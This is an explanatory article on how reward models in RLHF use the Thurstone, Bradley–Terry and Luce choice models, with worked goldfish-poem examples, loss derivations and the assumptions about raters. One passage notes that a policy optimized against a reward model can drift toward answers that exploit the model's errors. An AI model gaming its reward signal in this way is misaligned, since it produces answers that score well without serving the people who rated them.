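# Thurstone, Bradley–Terry and Luce choice models in reward modeling

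## Training a language model on human comparisons

Reward modeling is the part of language-model training that turns people's judgments of answers into numbers. A developer shows people two or more answers to the same prompt and records which they prefer. A neural network called the reward model learns to score answers so that the preferred ones tend to score higher. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score well. The full procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known when OpenAI said it had used the method to train ChatGPT.

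Turning people's choices into scores requires a rule that relates the scores of two answers to how often people pick each one, such as how often they pick an answer that scores 2 over one that scores 1. The usual rule comes from work on human choice by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone (1927), the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry (1952) and the psychologist R. Duncan Luce (1959). It relies on assumptions about how people choose, and the scores are meaningful only to the extent that those assumptions are true.

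### Why raters compare

The people who judge the answers are called raters, though sometimes a second language model does the job. Instead of asking raters for comparisons, a developer could ask them to write ideal answers for the model to imitate, or to grade single answers from one to five.

Writing demonstrations is slow, and a model that only imitates people will not do much better than they do. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) studied an extreme case, in which simulated robots had bodies very different from ours. People cannot demonstrate a backflip for such a robot, but they can watch two short clips and say which looks more like a backflip. About an hour of this feedback was enough to train a robot to do one.

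Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that people often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one from scratch. Meta's researchers checked 180 examples for *Llama 2* (2023) and found that their model's answers were often as good as those they had paid people to write, so they moved effort from writing answers to comparing them. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a model on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred its summaries to those written by the posts' authors about 65% of the time, even after a correction for length.

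People use a grading scale in very different ways. In a study of aesthetic judgments, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), one rater's average score was 2.30 out of 5 and another's was 3.65. The share of scores at the ends of the scale ranged from 10% for one rater to 81% for another. Comparisons remove this source of disagreement because they use no scale. The same raters' rankings were somewhat closer to the group consensus when they compared items, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.92, against 0.71 to 0.87 when they graded them. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also found comparing faster and more consistent than grading across eight participants.

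Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since raters can share a mistake. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) has evidence on both agreement and accuracy, with two language models as the raters. The models agreed on which answer was better 88% of the time when they compared answers directly and 75% when they scored them separately. The direct comparisons also matched the majority view of human raters more often (73%, against 63–69%).

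In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), raters scored answers one at a time and, in another round, scored the same answers in pairs, side by side. The two sets of scores were inconsistent for 58% of 500 pairs. The study attributes this to people attending to different qualities when they can see a rival answer. If that is right, a comparison may measure something slightly different from a grade, as well as being less noisy.

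A comparison also doesn't show how good the preferred answer is. In 35% of the safety comparisons for *Llama 2*, both answers were unsafe, but the rater still had to pick one.

### The pipeline on one prompt

Take a prompt that Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, put to two commercial models: write a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Poem A keeps to tidy rhyming couplets and ends with an ocean growing in the fish's heart. Poem B rhymes loosely and plays on the fish's supposed three-second memory. Neither is correct or incorrect, which is the kind of case developers want human judgment for. (The votes and probabilities below are invented.)

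**Supervised fine-tuning** starts from a model that has learned to predict the next word of ordinary text. Such a model may respond to the goldfish prompt by writing more prompts. So people write good answers to a range of prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate those answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts for this step. Its model, InstructGPT, set the pattern that later systems followed.

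The model can now be thought of as a *policy*, a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. For the goldfish prompt, it puts some probability on poem A, some on poem B, and the rest on a vast number of other poems. The policy at the end of this step is the *reference policy*, and the developer keeps a frozen copy of it for later use.

The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and raters compare them. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers at a time, then split each ranking into pairs, so four answers gave 6 comparisons and nine gave 36. The *Llama 2* team showed raters two answers at a time, mainly to cover more varied prompts, and collected over 1.4 million comparisons. The raters who produced the InstructGPT data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

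Say four raters read the goldfish poems, and three of them prefer A.

The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. Fitting it to the votes requires statistical methods.

A *probability model* is a formula that assigns a probability to each possible outcome. The simplest one for the two poems has a single unknown, $p$, the probability that a rater picks A. If $p = 0.75$, each new vote has a 75% chance of going to A and a 25% chance of going to B.

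The *likelihood* of a parameter setting is the probability it gives to the observed data. If $p$ is the probability that a vote goes to A, then three votes for A and one for B, in the order they arrived, have likelihood $0.5^4 = 0.063$ at $p = 0.5$, $0.9^3 \times 0.1 = 0.073$ at $p = 0.9$, and $0.75^3 \times 0.25 = 0.105$ at $p = 0.75$. The likelihood is highest at $p = 0.75$, so that is the maximum-likelihood estimate.

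With a million comparisons these products become extremely small, so developers work with logarithms. To compute the *cross-entropy loss*, they take minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each choice the raters made, then average over all the comparisons. For the four votes, the loss is 0.69 at $p = 0.5$, 0.65 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.56 at $p = 0.75$. A lower loss is better, and the loss ranks these values of $p$ in the same order as the likelihood does. Confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. At $p = 0.9$, each vote for A adds only 0.11 to the sum, while the one vote for B adds 2.30.

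A reward model gives each answer one score instead of giving each pair of answers a separate $p$. A fixed curve then converts the *difference* between two scores into a probability. On the curve that most developers use, a gap of 0 means 50%, a gap of 1.10 means 75% and a gap of 2.20 means 90%. Training on our four votes therefore moves the two scores towards a gap of 1.10. The loss is the same whether the scores are 1.10 and 0 or 6.10 and 5, so the zero point is a convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written answers averaged zero.

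A network is useful here because it can score poems no rater has seen. Its accuracy depends a lot on how clearly the rater preferred one answer. On held-out data, the helpfulness reward model in *Llama 2* scored the rater's choice higher 81% of the time when the rater had called it significantly better, and 55% of the time when the difference was negligible or the rater was unsure. The second figure is close to chance, but raters also agree with each other less on such pairs.

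**Training the policy.** The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. The raters are no longer involved at this stage.

Left alone, this goes wrong. The reward model is only an approximation, and it has seen only certain kinds of text. A policy under pressure to score well can drift towards answers that exploit its errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and they measure the distance by *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler):

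$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the new policy gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ is the probability that the reference policy gives to it. If the two policies are identical, the KL divergence between them is 0. The developer picks a number $\beta$ and trains the new policy to maximize the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence.

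Suppose that only the two goldfish poems exist, that the reference policy writes each half the time, and that A scores 1.10 and B scores 0.

| How often the policy writes A | Average reward | KL divergence | Total with β = 1 | Total with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 75% | 0.82 | 0.13 | **0.69** | 0.76 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.62 | **0.80** |
| 100% | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

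With $\beta = 1$, the best policy writes poem A 75% of the time. This matches the raters' votes only because the reference policy was evenly split and $\beta$ was exactly 1. With the same four votes, the best share rises to 90% at $\beta = 0.5$, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the policy would write A almost every time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) warns that when the penalty is weak, even a small gap in reward can move a lot of probability, so a seemingly minor error in the reward model can become a large one in the policy.

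Summing over every possible answer is infeasible, so real systems use the answers the policy writes during training to estimate the divergence. Stiennon and colleagues include the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its answers similar to the text the reward model was trained on.

Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with RLHF, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

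*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reports that developers now also train on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics, and that this training takes a growing share of the computing. Developers still rely heavily on comparisons to train style, tone and other qualities that no program can check. Some skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO usually relies on the same curve, and so on the same assumptions.

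### What the method assumes about people

The first assumption is that **one utility lies behind all the choices**. Each answer has a single hidden number, its latent utility, and people tend to pick the answer with the higher one. A poem's rhyme, humor and length must all be combined into that number. This assumption is testable because it implies that if poem A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C. If raters usually prefer C to A instead, no set of utilities can fit their choices. The usual logistic curve also fixes the rates, so if A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, A must beat C 90% of the time.

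The second is **independence of irrelevant alternatives** in Luce's sense: the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what other options are available. (Kenneth Arrow used the same name for a different condition, about how groups rank options.) Raters chose poem A over poem B by three to one. If people then choose their favorite from A, B and a third poem that copies A except for a word or two, the assumption requires that they still pick A three times as often as B. It seems likelier that the fans of A will split between A and its copy, and an even split would cut the odds to three to two. Language models often produce near-copies, and raters in the InstructGPT project saw up to nine answers at once.

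The third is that **raters are interchangeable**. The reward model takes the prompt and the answer as input, but no information about the rater. This implies a view, described by Halpern and colleagues, that there is a common truth about which answer is better and that disagreement between raters is noise around it.

The goldfish votes could have two explanations. Every rater might pick A three times out of four, or three quarters of raters might always prefer the tidy couplets while the other quarter always prefer the joke about memory. With one vote per rater, the data look the same either way, and the reward model learns the same gap of 1.10.

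Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested how well the models predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the held-out group and 72.4% for raters whose groups were in the training data, so the reward models generalized fairly well to new contractors. But all the contractors had passed the same screening test and worked from the same written instructions, and the researchers say that their language model follows the preferences of a specific group of people. Among the public at large, the second story about the goldfish may well be true. A policy that nearly always writes poem A would then give a quarter of its readers the poem they like less nearly every time.

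## The choice models of Thurstone, Bradley and Terry, and Luce

A *link function* is the curve that turns a difference in scores into a probability, and most developers use the logistic curve. Psychologists, a mathematician interested in chess, statisticians and economists all arrived at this curve or one very close to it, but they started from different questions and made different assumptions.

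### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Thurstone wanted to measure things that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a sample of handwriting. People can say which of two samples is better, but the same person may answer differently on another day. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone used that inconsistency to measure how far apart two samples are. They are far apart if a person nearly always prefers the same one, and close together if the choices split almost evenly.

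Thurstone supposed that each sample evokes an impression, which he called a discriminal process, and that the impression varies from one occasion to the next. Impressions of sample 1 follow a normal distribution with mean $S_1$ and standard deviation $\sigma_1$, and those of sample 2 follow a normal distribution with mean $S_2$ and standard deviation $\sigma_2$. The two impressions may be correlated, with coefficient $r$. The person picks whichever sample makes the stronger impression at that moment.

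The difference between the two impressions is then also normal, with mean $S_1 - S_2$, so the probability that the person prefers sample 1 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{S_1 - S_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Thurstone wrote the law the other way round, to get from an observed proportion to a distance:

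$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $x_{12}$ is the point on the bell curve that matches the observed proportion. For 75% it is 0.674.

The correlation term $r$ covers two opposing effects. A judge in a generous mood may think better of both samples, which makes $r$ positive, but a very fine sample can also make the other look worse, which makes $r$ negative.

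If every pair has its own correlation, there are always more unknowns than observed proportions. Thurstone therefore assumed a single $r$ for the whole series. With $n$ samples, that leaves $2n - 1$ unknowns and $n(n-1)/2$ observed proportions, so at least five samples are needed (nine unknowns, ten proportions).

He then simplified the law in stages. In the last, Case V, the correlation is zero and all the standard deviations are equal:

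$$P(1 \succ 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{S_1 - S_2}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

A sample that beats another 75% of the time is $0.674 \times 1.414\,\sigma = 0.95\,\sigma$ above it.

Case V is the version most like a modern reward model. Thurstone thought it suitable for "rather coarse scaling" and warned against assuming equal spreads without an experimental test. In an example from *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, impressions of B vary 1.5 times as much as impressions of A, and impressions of C vary 1.5 times as much as those of B. B is one unit above A, and C is 1.5 units above B. People then prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, so Case V assigns the two gaps the same size, although the second is 1.5 times the first. Comparing C with A barely reveals the error, because people prefer C 84.5% of the time and Case V predicts 86.6%.

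The basic law describes one person who compares each pair many times, but reward-model data usually come from many raters who each see a pair once. Thurstone treated that situation separately, as Case II, and said it needed an extra assumption. He had defined the scale so that one person's impressions are normal, but impressions across a group need not be normal on the same scale. He considered it safe to assume they were unless prejudices about particular features of the samples had "split" the group "in some curious way". The goldfish raters would be split in this way if some always wanted tidy couplets and the rest always wanted the joke about memory.

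### Strengths and odds

In 1929 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a method for rating chess players from tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered the model in 1952, and it was named after them, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023).

The model gives each player a positive strength $\pi$, and the probability that player $i$ beats player $j$ is

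$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

The odds that player $i$ beats player $j$ are therefore $\pi_i / \pi_j$. On average, a player with strength 3 beats a player with strength 1 three times for every loss. Doubling every player's strength doesn't change the odds, since they depend only on the ratio of strengths.

Reward models use the logarithm of strength, $u_i = \log \pi_i$, which can be any number, positive or negative. Ratios of strengths become differences:

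$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}}$$

This is the logistic curve, and the gap of 1.10 between the goldfish poems is the logarithm of 3.

The statistician I. J. Good gave one reason in 1955 for combining strengths in this way: the model follows if odds multiply. For example, if the odds of A beating B are 3 to 1 and the odds of B beating C are 2 to 1, the odds of A beating C must be 6 to 1. The strength $\pi_i$ can then be defined as the odds that player $i$ beats a reference player, who can be any of the players. The odds of $i$ beating $j$ are the odds of $i$ beating the reference player times the odds of the reference player beating $j$, or $\pi_i \times 1/\pi_j$.

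Hamilton and colleagues also report Thomas Jech's 1983 argument for multiplying odds. Suppose A and C never meet but both play B. Jech counts A as ahead of C if A beats B and B beats C, counts C as ahead if both results go the other way, and ignores the remaining cases. The odds that A is ahead of C are then exactly the odds that A beats B times the odds that B beats C. Jech concluded that this was the "one and only one correct way" to compare records in an incomplete tournament. Hamilton and colleagues call this a little bold, and it is, because the argument assumes that results against B predict what would happen if A and C met. That assumption might fail in chess, for example, where a player's style might suit one opponent and not another.

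A third route, from Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber in 1963, starts from the idea that a player's total number of wins should contain everything the data reveal about that player's strength, once we know who played whom. Imagine a tournament in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Reverse all three results and every player still has one win. If only totals count, the two tournaments must be equally probable, whatever the strengths:

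$$P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ C)\,P(C \succ A) = P(B \succ A)\,P(C \succ B)\,P(A \succ C)$$

Rearranging this equation gives Good's rule about odds. The equation also implies that separate Bradley–Terry strengths fitted to a fixed schedule of comparisons depend only on the win totals, so a dataset full of cycles can produce the same strengths as a dataset with none.

### Luce's choice axiom

Luce needed neither hidden impressions nor tournaments. In 1959 he placed a condition directly on the probabilities with which people choose. Let $T$ be a full set of options, let $S$ be a smaller set taken from it, and let $P_T(i)$ be the probability that a person choosing from $T$ picks option $i$. If every option has some chance of being picked, the *choice axiom* is

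$$P_S(i) = \frac{P_T(i)}{\sum_{k \in S} P_T(k)}$$

To predict choices from the smaller set, we drop the missing options from the full set's probabilities and rescale the rest to add up to one. Suppose readers choosing among three goldfish poems pick A 69% of the time, B 23% and C 8%. Without C, the axiom implies that they would pick A 69/(69 + 23), or 75%, of the time.

The axiom forces choice probabilities to be proportional to a fixed positive number for each option. Define $v_i = c\,P_T(i)$ for any positive constant $c$. Substituting into the axiom gives

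$$P_S(i) = \frac{v_i/c}{\sum_{k \in S} v_k/c} = \frac{v_i}{\sum_{k \in S} v_k}$$

The constant cancels, so the scale values are fixed except for their unit. Conversely, any choice rule of this form satisfies the axiom. With two options in $S$, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. In any set that contains both $i$ and $j$, the odds of choosing $i$ over $j$ are $v_i / v_j$, regardless of the other options. This property is independence of irrelevant alternatives in Luce's sense.

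The proof is short because the axiom already contains nearly all of the conclusion, so the axiom itself has to be plausible. Luce pictured a person choosing in two steps, first narrowing $T$ down to $S$ and then picking from $S$. The axiom requires this to give the same probability as a direct choice, for every $S$. Luce thought this reasonable for simple decisions, but he expected the result of complex decisions made in many stages to depend on how the person grouped the options. A rater given nine long answers may well be closer to the complex case, and near-copies among the options are known to cause problems even in simple decisions.

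In 1975 the statistician Robin Plackett applied the same rule to rankings. A person picks the best option by Luce's formula, then the best of those remaining, and so on to the end. This is the *Plackett–Luce model*. For a ranking with option 1 first and option $n$ last,

$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ n) = \prod_{j=1}^{n-1} \frac{v_j}{v_j + v_{j+1} + \dots + v_n}$$

If poems A, B and C have the scale values 9, 3 and 1, which match the choice shares above, the order A, B, C has probability $9/13 \times 3/4 = 52\%$. The order C, B, A has probability $1/13 \times 3/12 = 2\%$. The three orders that put A ahead of B have a total probability of 75%, which agrees with the pairwise model.

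### Utility plus noise

Economists usually assume that a person picks the option with the highest utility and that an analyst can observe only part of what determines it. The utility of option $i$ is $U_i = u_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $u_i$ is the systematic part and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. This is a *random utility model*. Thurstone's Case V has the same form, with normal noise.

The economist Daniel McFadden brought a different kind of noise into econometrics in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). He developed what economists call the logit model, in which each option's noise is an independent draw from a *Gumbel* distribution (also called the double exponential). The Gumbel looks like a bell curve with a longer right tail. The probability that a draw falls below $x$ is $F(x) = \exp(-e^{-x})$.

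Option $i$ wins if its utility is some value $x$ and every other utility is below $x$. Adding up over all possible values of $x$ gives

$$P(i) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \underbrace{e^{-(x-u_i)}\exp\!\left(-e^{-(x-u_i)}\right)}_{\text{density of } U_i \text{ at } x} \;\prod_{j \ne i} \underbrace{\exp\!\left(-e^{-(x-u_j)}\right)}_{P(U_j < x)}\; dx$$

The exponentials combine into a single term. Writing $Z = \sum_j e^{u_j}$ for the sum over all the options, including $i$,

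$$P(i) = e^{u_i}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-x}\exp\!\left(-Z e^{-x}\right) dx$$

Now substitute $t = e^{-x}$. The integral becomes $\int_0^\infty e^{-Zt}\,dt = 1/Z$, and so

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

This is Luce's rule with $v_i = e^{u_i}$. With two options, it reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that sorting the options by their noisy utilities produces Plackett–Luce rankings.

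According to Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, the psychologists Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley had connected Gumbel noise with Luce's rule by 1965, before McFadden did.

The Gumbel distribution is convenient because it gives the integral a simple answer. W. A. Thompson and Jagbir Singh offered a psychological reason for using it in 1967. Suppose an impression is made up of many small reactions. If a person averages them, the impression tends towards a normal distribution, which leads to Thurstone's model. If only the strongest reaction counts, the impression tends, for many kinds of reaction, towards a Gumbel distribution, which leads to Bradley–Terry. It is hard to say which is closer to what happens when someone reads a poem.

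### How much the choice of curve matters

If answer A beats answer B 75% of the time, and B beats answer C 75% of the time, how often should A beat C?

Bradley–Terry gives the familiar 90%, because two sets of 3-to-1 odds multiply to 9 to 1.

Under Thurstone's Case V, each 75% win rate corresponds to a distance of 0.674 on the bell curve. The two distances add up to 1.349, and $\Phi(1.349) = 0.911$, so A should beat C about 91% of the time.

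The predictions separate further out. Extend the chain with D and E, each losing to the answer before it 75% of the time:

| Comparison | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone Case V |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 75% | 75% |
| A against C | 90% | 91.1% |
| A against D | 96.4% | 97.8% |
| A against E | 98.8% | 99.7% |

In the last row, Bradley–Terry predicts an upset about once in 82 comparisons and Thurstone about once in 287, so votes against a large score gap are much less surprising under Bradley–Terry.

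Telling the curves apart in the middle of the range takes a lot of data. Even if the two 75% figures were known exactly, it would take about 2,800 votes between A and C for the difference between 90% and 91.1% to reach twice the standard error. A table in Luce's 1959 book shows that the two models make almost identical predictions for pairs. Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted models are usually very similar, and *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) cites a 1992 paper by Stern suggesting that the choice between them matters little in applications. When a conference attendee asked Hamilton why she should prefer Bradley–Terry to Thurstone, he gave only a vague answer about simplicity and convenience.

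In 1969 Dawkins proposed a model of animal choice whose link function has yet another shape. It predicts that A will be chosen over C 87.5% of the time. Yellott notes that all three models fit the data from Dawkins's many pairwise experiments very well.

*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) gives a formal test of whether pairwise data could have come from a given link function with some set of scores. When every item is compared with every other, the smallest departure from the model that any such test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{nk}$, where $n$ is the number of items and $k$ the number of comparisons per pair. The test needs items that are compared with several others, but many preference datasets have only two answers per prompt. With two answers, any of these curves can fit any percentage perfectly.

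### Why pairs cannot identify the noise

Luce's axiom restricts observable choices, while Thurstone's theory describes a hidden process. Yellott worked out when the two agree, for models of Thurstone's type in which the noise terms are independent and share one distribution, which need not be normal. If people choose from sets of three as well as from pairs, such a model satisfies Luce's axiom only when the noise is Gumbel.

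With pairs alone, the noise need not be Gumbel. Noise affects a vote between two answers only through the difference between their noise terms. Ernest Adams and Samuel Messick showed in 1957 that a model of this type matches Luce's axiom on pairs exactly when those differences follow a logistic distribution. Gumbel noise has logistic differences, but so does Gumbel noise flipped left to right, because flipping only reverses the sign of each difference and the logistic distribution is symmetric. Yellott also cites an example, found by R. G. Laha in 1964, that has no obvious relation to the Gumbel.

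Return to the three poems with scale values 9, 3 and 1. Ordinary and flipped Gumbel noise give identical predictions for every pair. Offer all three poems at once, and they disagree:

| Poem chosen from three | Gumbel noise | Flipped Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|
| A | 69.2% | 72.7% |
| B | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| C | 7.7% | 4.2% |

Under flipped noise, adding C to the set raises the odds of A over B from 3 to about 3.15, which violates Luce's axiom. This violation can't be detected from pairwise votes, however many are collected, so a reward model's perfect fit to pairwise data isn't evidence of how people choose from a longer list.

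Normal noise is an exception, because Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that if the difference between two independent noise terms is normal, both terms must be normal. Thurstone seems to have assumed this nine years earlier. If the noise terms can be dependent, we cannot identify their distribution from choices. For example, a good mood that adds the same amount to every answer's utility never changes which answer is chosen, so this shared part of the noise could follow any distribution.

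Choices from larger sets don't always identify the noise either. *A note on equivalent Thurstone models* proves that, for any number of options, there are two different types of independent noise that give identical choice probabilities for sets up to that size and different ones when one more option is added. This disproves Yellott's 1977 guess that choices from three options would always be enough to identify the noise, though they are enough for the Gumbel.

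Because the Gumbel distribution is asymmetric, choosing the best option and choosing the worst follow different rules. Luce noticed in 1959 that if people pick the highest noisy utility as best and the lowest as worst, his axiom cannot hold for both tasks unless all the options are equally good. In the example, Plackett–Luce puts poem C last 72.7% of the time. If readers instead picked the worst poem by Luce's rule, with the scale values inverted, they would pick C 69.2% of the time. So ranking from the top down and ranking from the bottom up can give different results, even when every pairwise probability is the same.

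Yellott also found a weaker condition that leads to Luce's axiom. Suppose a person choosing one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk is instead offered ten identical servings of each. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should stay the same. In a model of Thurstone's type, the best of the ten coffees has the largest of ten noise terms. For the choice probabilities to stay the same, the largest of ten terms must have the same distribution as a single term, apart from a shift, and the same must be true for any other number of copies. Only the Gumbel distribution has this property. The condition covers only cases in which every option gains the same number of copies, and a language model's near-copies are rarely distributed that evenly.

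### What the models have in common

Case V, Bradley–Terry and Luce's rule all give each item one number and predict a pairwise choice from the difference between the two items' numbers (or from their ratio, before taking logarithms). This is a large simplification. Nine answers form 36 pairs, and in principle each pair could have its own probability. The models fit all 36 probabilities with only eight free numbers, since only differences matter and one of the nine numbers can be set to zero.

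The models also share a property called *strong stochastic transitivity*. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. For example, if A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A must beat C at least 75% of the time. This is because the gaps from A to B and from B to C are not negative, so the gap from A to C is at least as large as either of them, and the win rate never falls as the gap grows. Fang and colleagues note that researchers have questioned how widely this property holds, and preferences that run in a circle violate it.

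Thurstone's general law doesn't have this property, because it allows some items to evoke more varied impressions than others. Suppose A and B are conventional poems, and C is a strange one that seems brilliant on some readings and awful on others. Let A score 1.1, B 0.1 and C 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for A and B and 3 for C, and no correlation. Then A beats B 92% of the time and B beats C 51% of the time, but A beats C only 64% of the time. A standard reward model cannot represent this pattern, because it gives each poem a single score and doesn't represent how much reactions to it vary.

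### What the scores originally measured

The scores in the same formula can be interpreted very differently. For Thurstone, a score was the perceived amount of some attribute, such as weight or excellence, and he insisted that the experimenter first specify which attribute people should judge. He said little about what happened inside the judge, and in *Psychophysical Analysis* he chose the term "discriminal process" because he wanted one "as noncommittal as possible". He also called the psychological scale "at best an artificial construct", useful to the extent that it fits the judgments consistently.

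Zermelo called his parameters *Spielstärken*, or playing strengths. A strength summarizes how a player tends to do against others, and wins are directly observable. Luce's scale value is a propensity to choose. It describes how often people pick an option, not what they perceive or enjoy. In McFadden's tradition the number is a utility, meaning what the option is worth to the person choosing. Economists often use the noise term to represent differences between people as well as variation within one person, whereas Thurstone began with variation within a single observer.

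None of these scales measured moral value or what is good for society. Thurstone came closest. *The Measurement of Value* describes using his law to measure "social values", but these were people's judgments of the relative seriousness of offenses. *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* applies Case V to one group's comparisons of nationalities, and the resulting scale describes that group's preferences, including its prejudices.

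In a 1931 study, Thurstone asked 240 children in Mendota, Illinois, to compare 13 delinquent acts in pairs and say which act in each pair deserved the harsher punishment. About a week later he showed them a film about the life of a gambler and had them make the comparisons again. The second set of comparisons gave different scale values for the same acts.

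## How a choice model becomes the loss of a reward model

Thurstone's 13 delinquent acts make only 78 pairs, so he could collect many votes on each pair and give every act its own scale value. A developer training a reward model may have hundreds of thousands of answers, and raters often see each one only once. The developer also needs scores for answers that don't exist yet, because the policy keeps generating new ones as it trains. A network therefore has to produce the scores, but the formula that turns them into probabilities stays the same.

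### From a table of strengths to a network

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modeling with chatbot arenas, where people vote on answers from competing language models. In one arena, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, or about 26,000 per model, which is plenty to estimate a separate Bradley–Terry strength for each. In general, the number of random pairings needed to estimate $N$ strengths grows at least as fast as $N \log N$, but reward-model data often contain only $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ answers.

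A table of strengths can't be estimated from so few votes. If poem A beats poem B in their only comparison, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between their strengths grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. There is also no comparison linking the goldfish poems to the answers to another prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the classical condition for estimating the strengths of a fixed set of items, up to one shared constant: the comparison graph must be strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. Separate pairs of answers never satisfy this condition.

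Sports analysts have a similar problem when they want to rate a team that has not played yet. One solution, which Sun and colleagues trace to Springall in 1973, is to compute the score from measured features of the item. If $\phi_i$ is the list of item $i$'s features and $\eta$ is a list of weights, the score is the weighted sum $r_i = \eta \cdot \phi_i$, and

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma\big(\eta \cdot (\phi_i - \phi_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

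This is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two items' features. The number of unknowns now depends on the number of features, not the number of items.

Suppose we rate each goldfish poem from 0 to 1 on the tidiness of its rhymes and on its humor, and the fitted weights are 2 for tidiness and 1 for humor. Poem A, rated 0.9 and 0.2, scores 2.0. Poem B, rated 0.1 and 0.7, scores 0.9, so the gap is 1.10, as before. Now take a new poem that nobody has compared with any other. If it is rated 0.5 and 0.5, it scores 1.5, and the model predicts that it would beat B 65% of the time and A 38% of the time.

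In a reward model, a language model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called features (4,096 of them for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, as Liu, Shi and Sun note), and a last linear layer computes their weighted sum. Training usually adjusts the whole network, so the features change along with the last layer's weights. The standard recipe that *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes takes the score from the output at the answer's final token (a token is a small piece of text) and discards the outputs at all earlier tokens.

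### The loss and its gradient

Let $y_w$ be the answer the rater chose for prompt $x$, let $y_l$ be the one the rater rejected, and let $d = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)$ be the gap between their scores. The model gives the rater's choice a probability of $\sigma(d)$, so the cross-entropy loss for the pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

To see how each comparison changes the network, we need the gradient. The derivative of $\sigma(d)$ is $\sigma(d)(1 - \sigma(d))$, and therefore

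$$\frac{dL}{dd} = -\frac{\sigma(d)\,(1 - \sigma(d))}{\sigma(d)} = -(1 - \sigma(d)) = -\sigma(-d)$$

If $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\,\sigma(-d)\,\big[\nabla_\theta r(x, y_w) - \nabla_\theta r(x, y_l)\big]$$

A training step moves against the gradient, so it raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. The weight on the pair, $\sigma(-d)$, is the probability the model assigned to the losing answer being preferred.

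| Score gap in favor of the rater's choice | Predicted probability of that choice | Loss | Weight on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Training therefore concentrates on the comparisons where the model ranks the responses differently from the rater. The loss does not distinguish the model's mistakes from the rater's, and some of these comparisons are of each kind.

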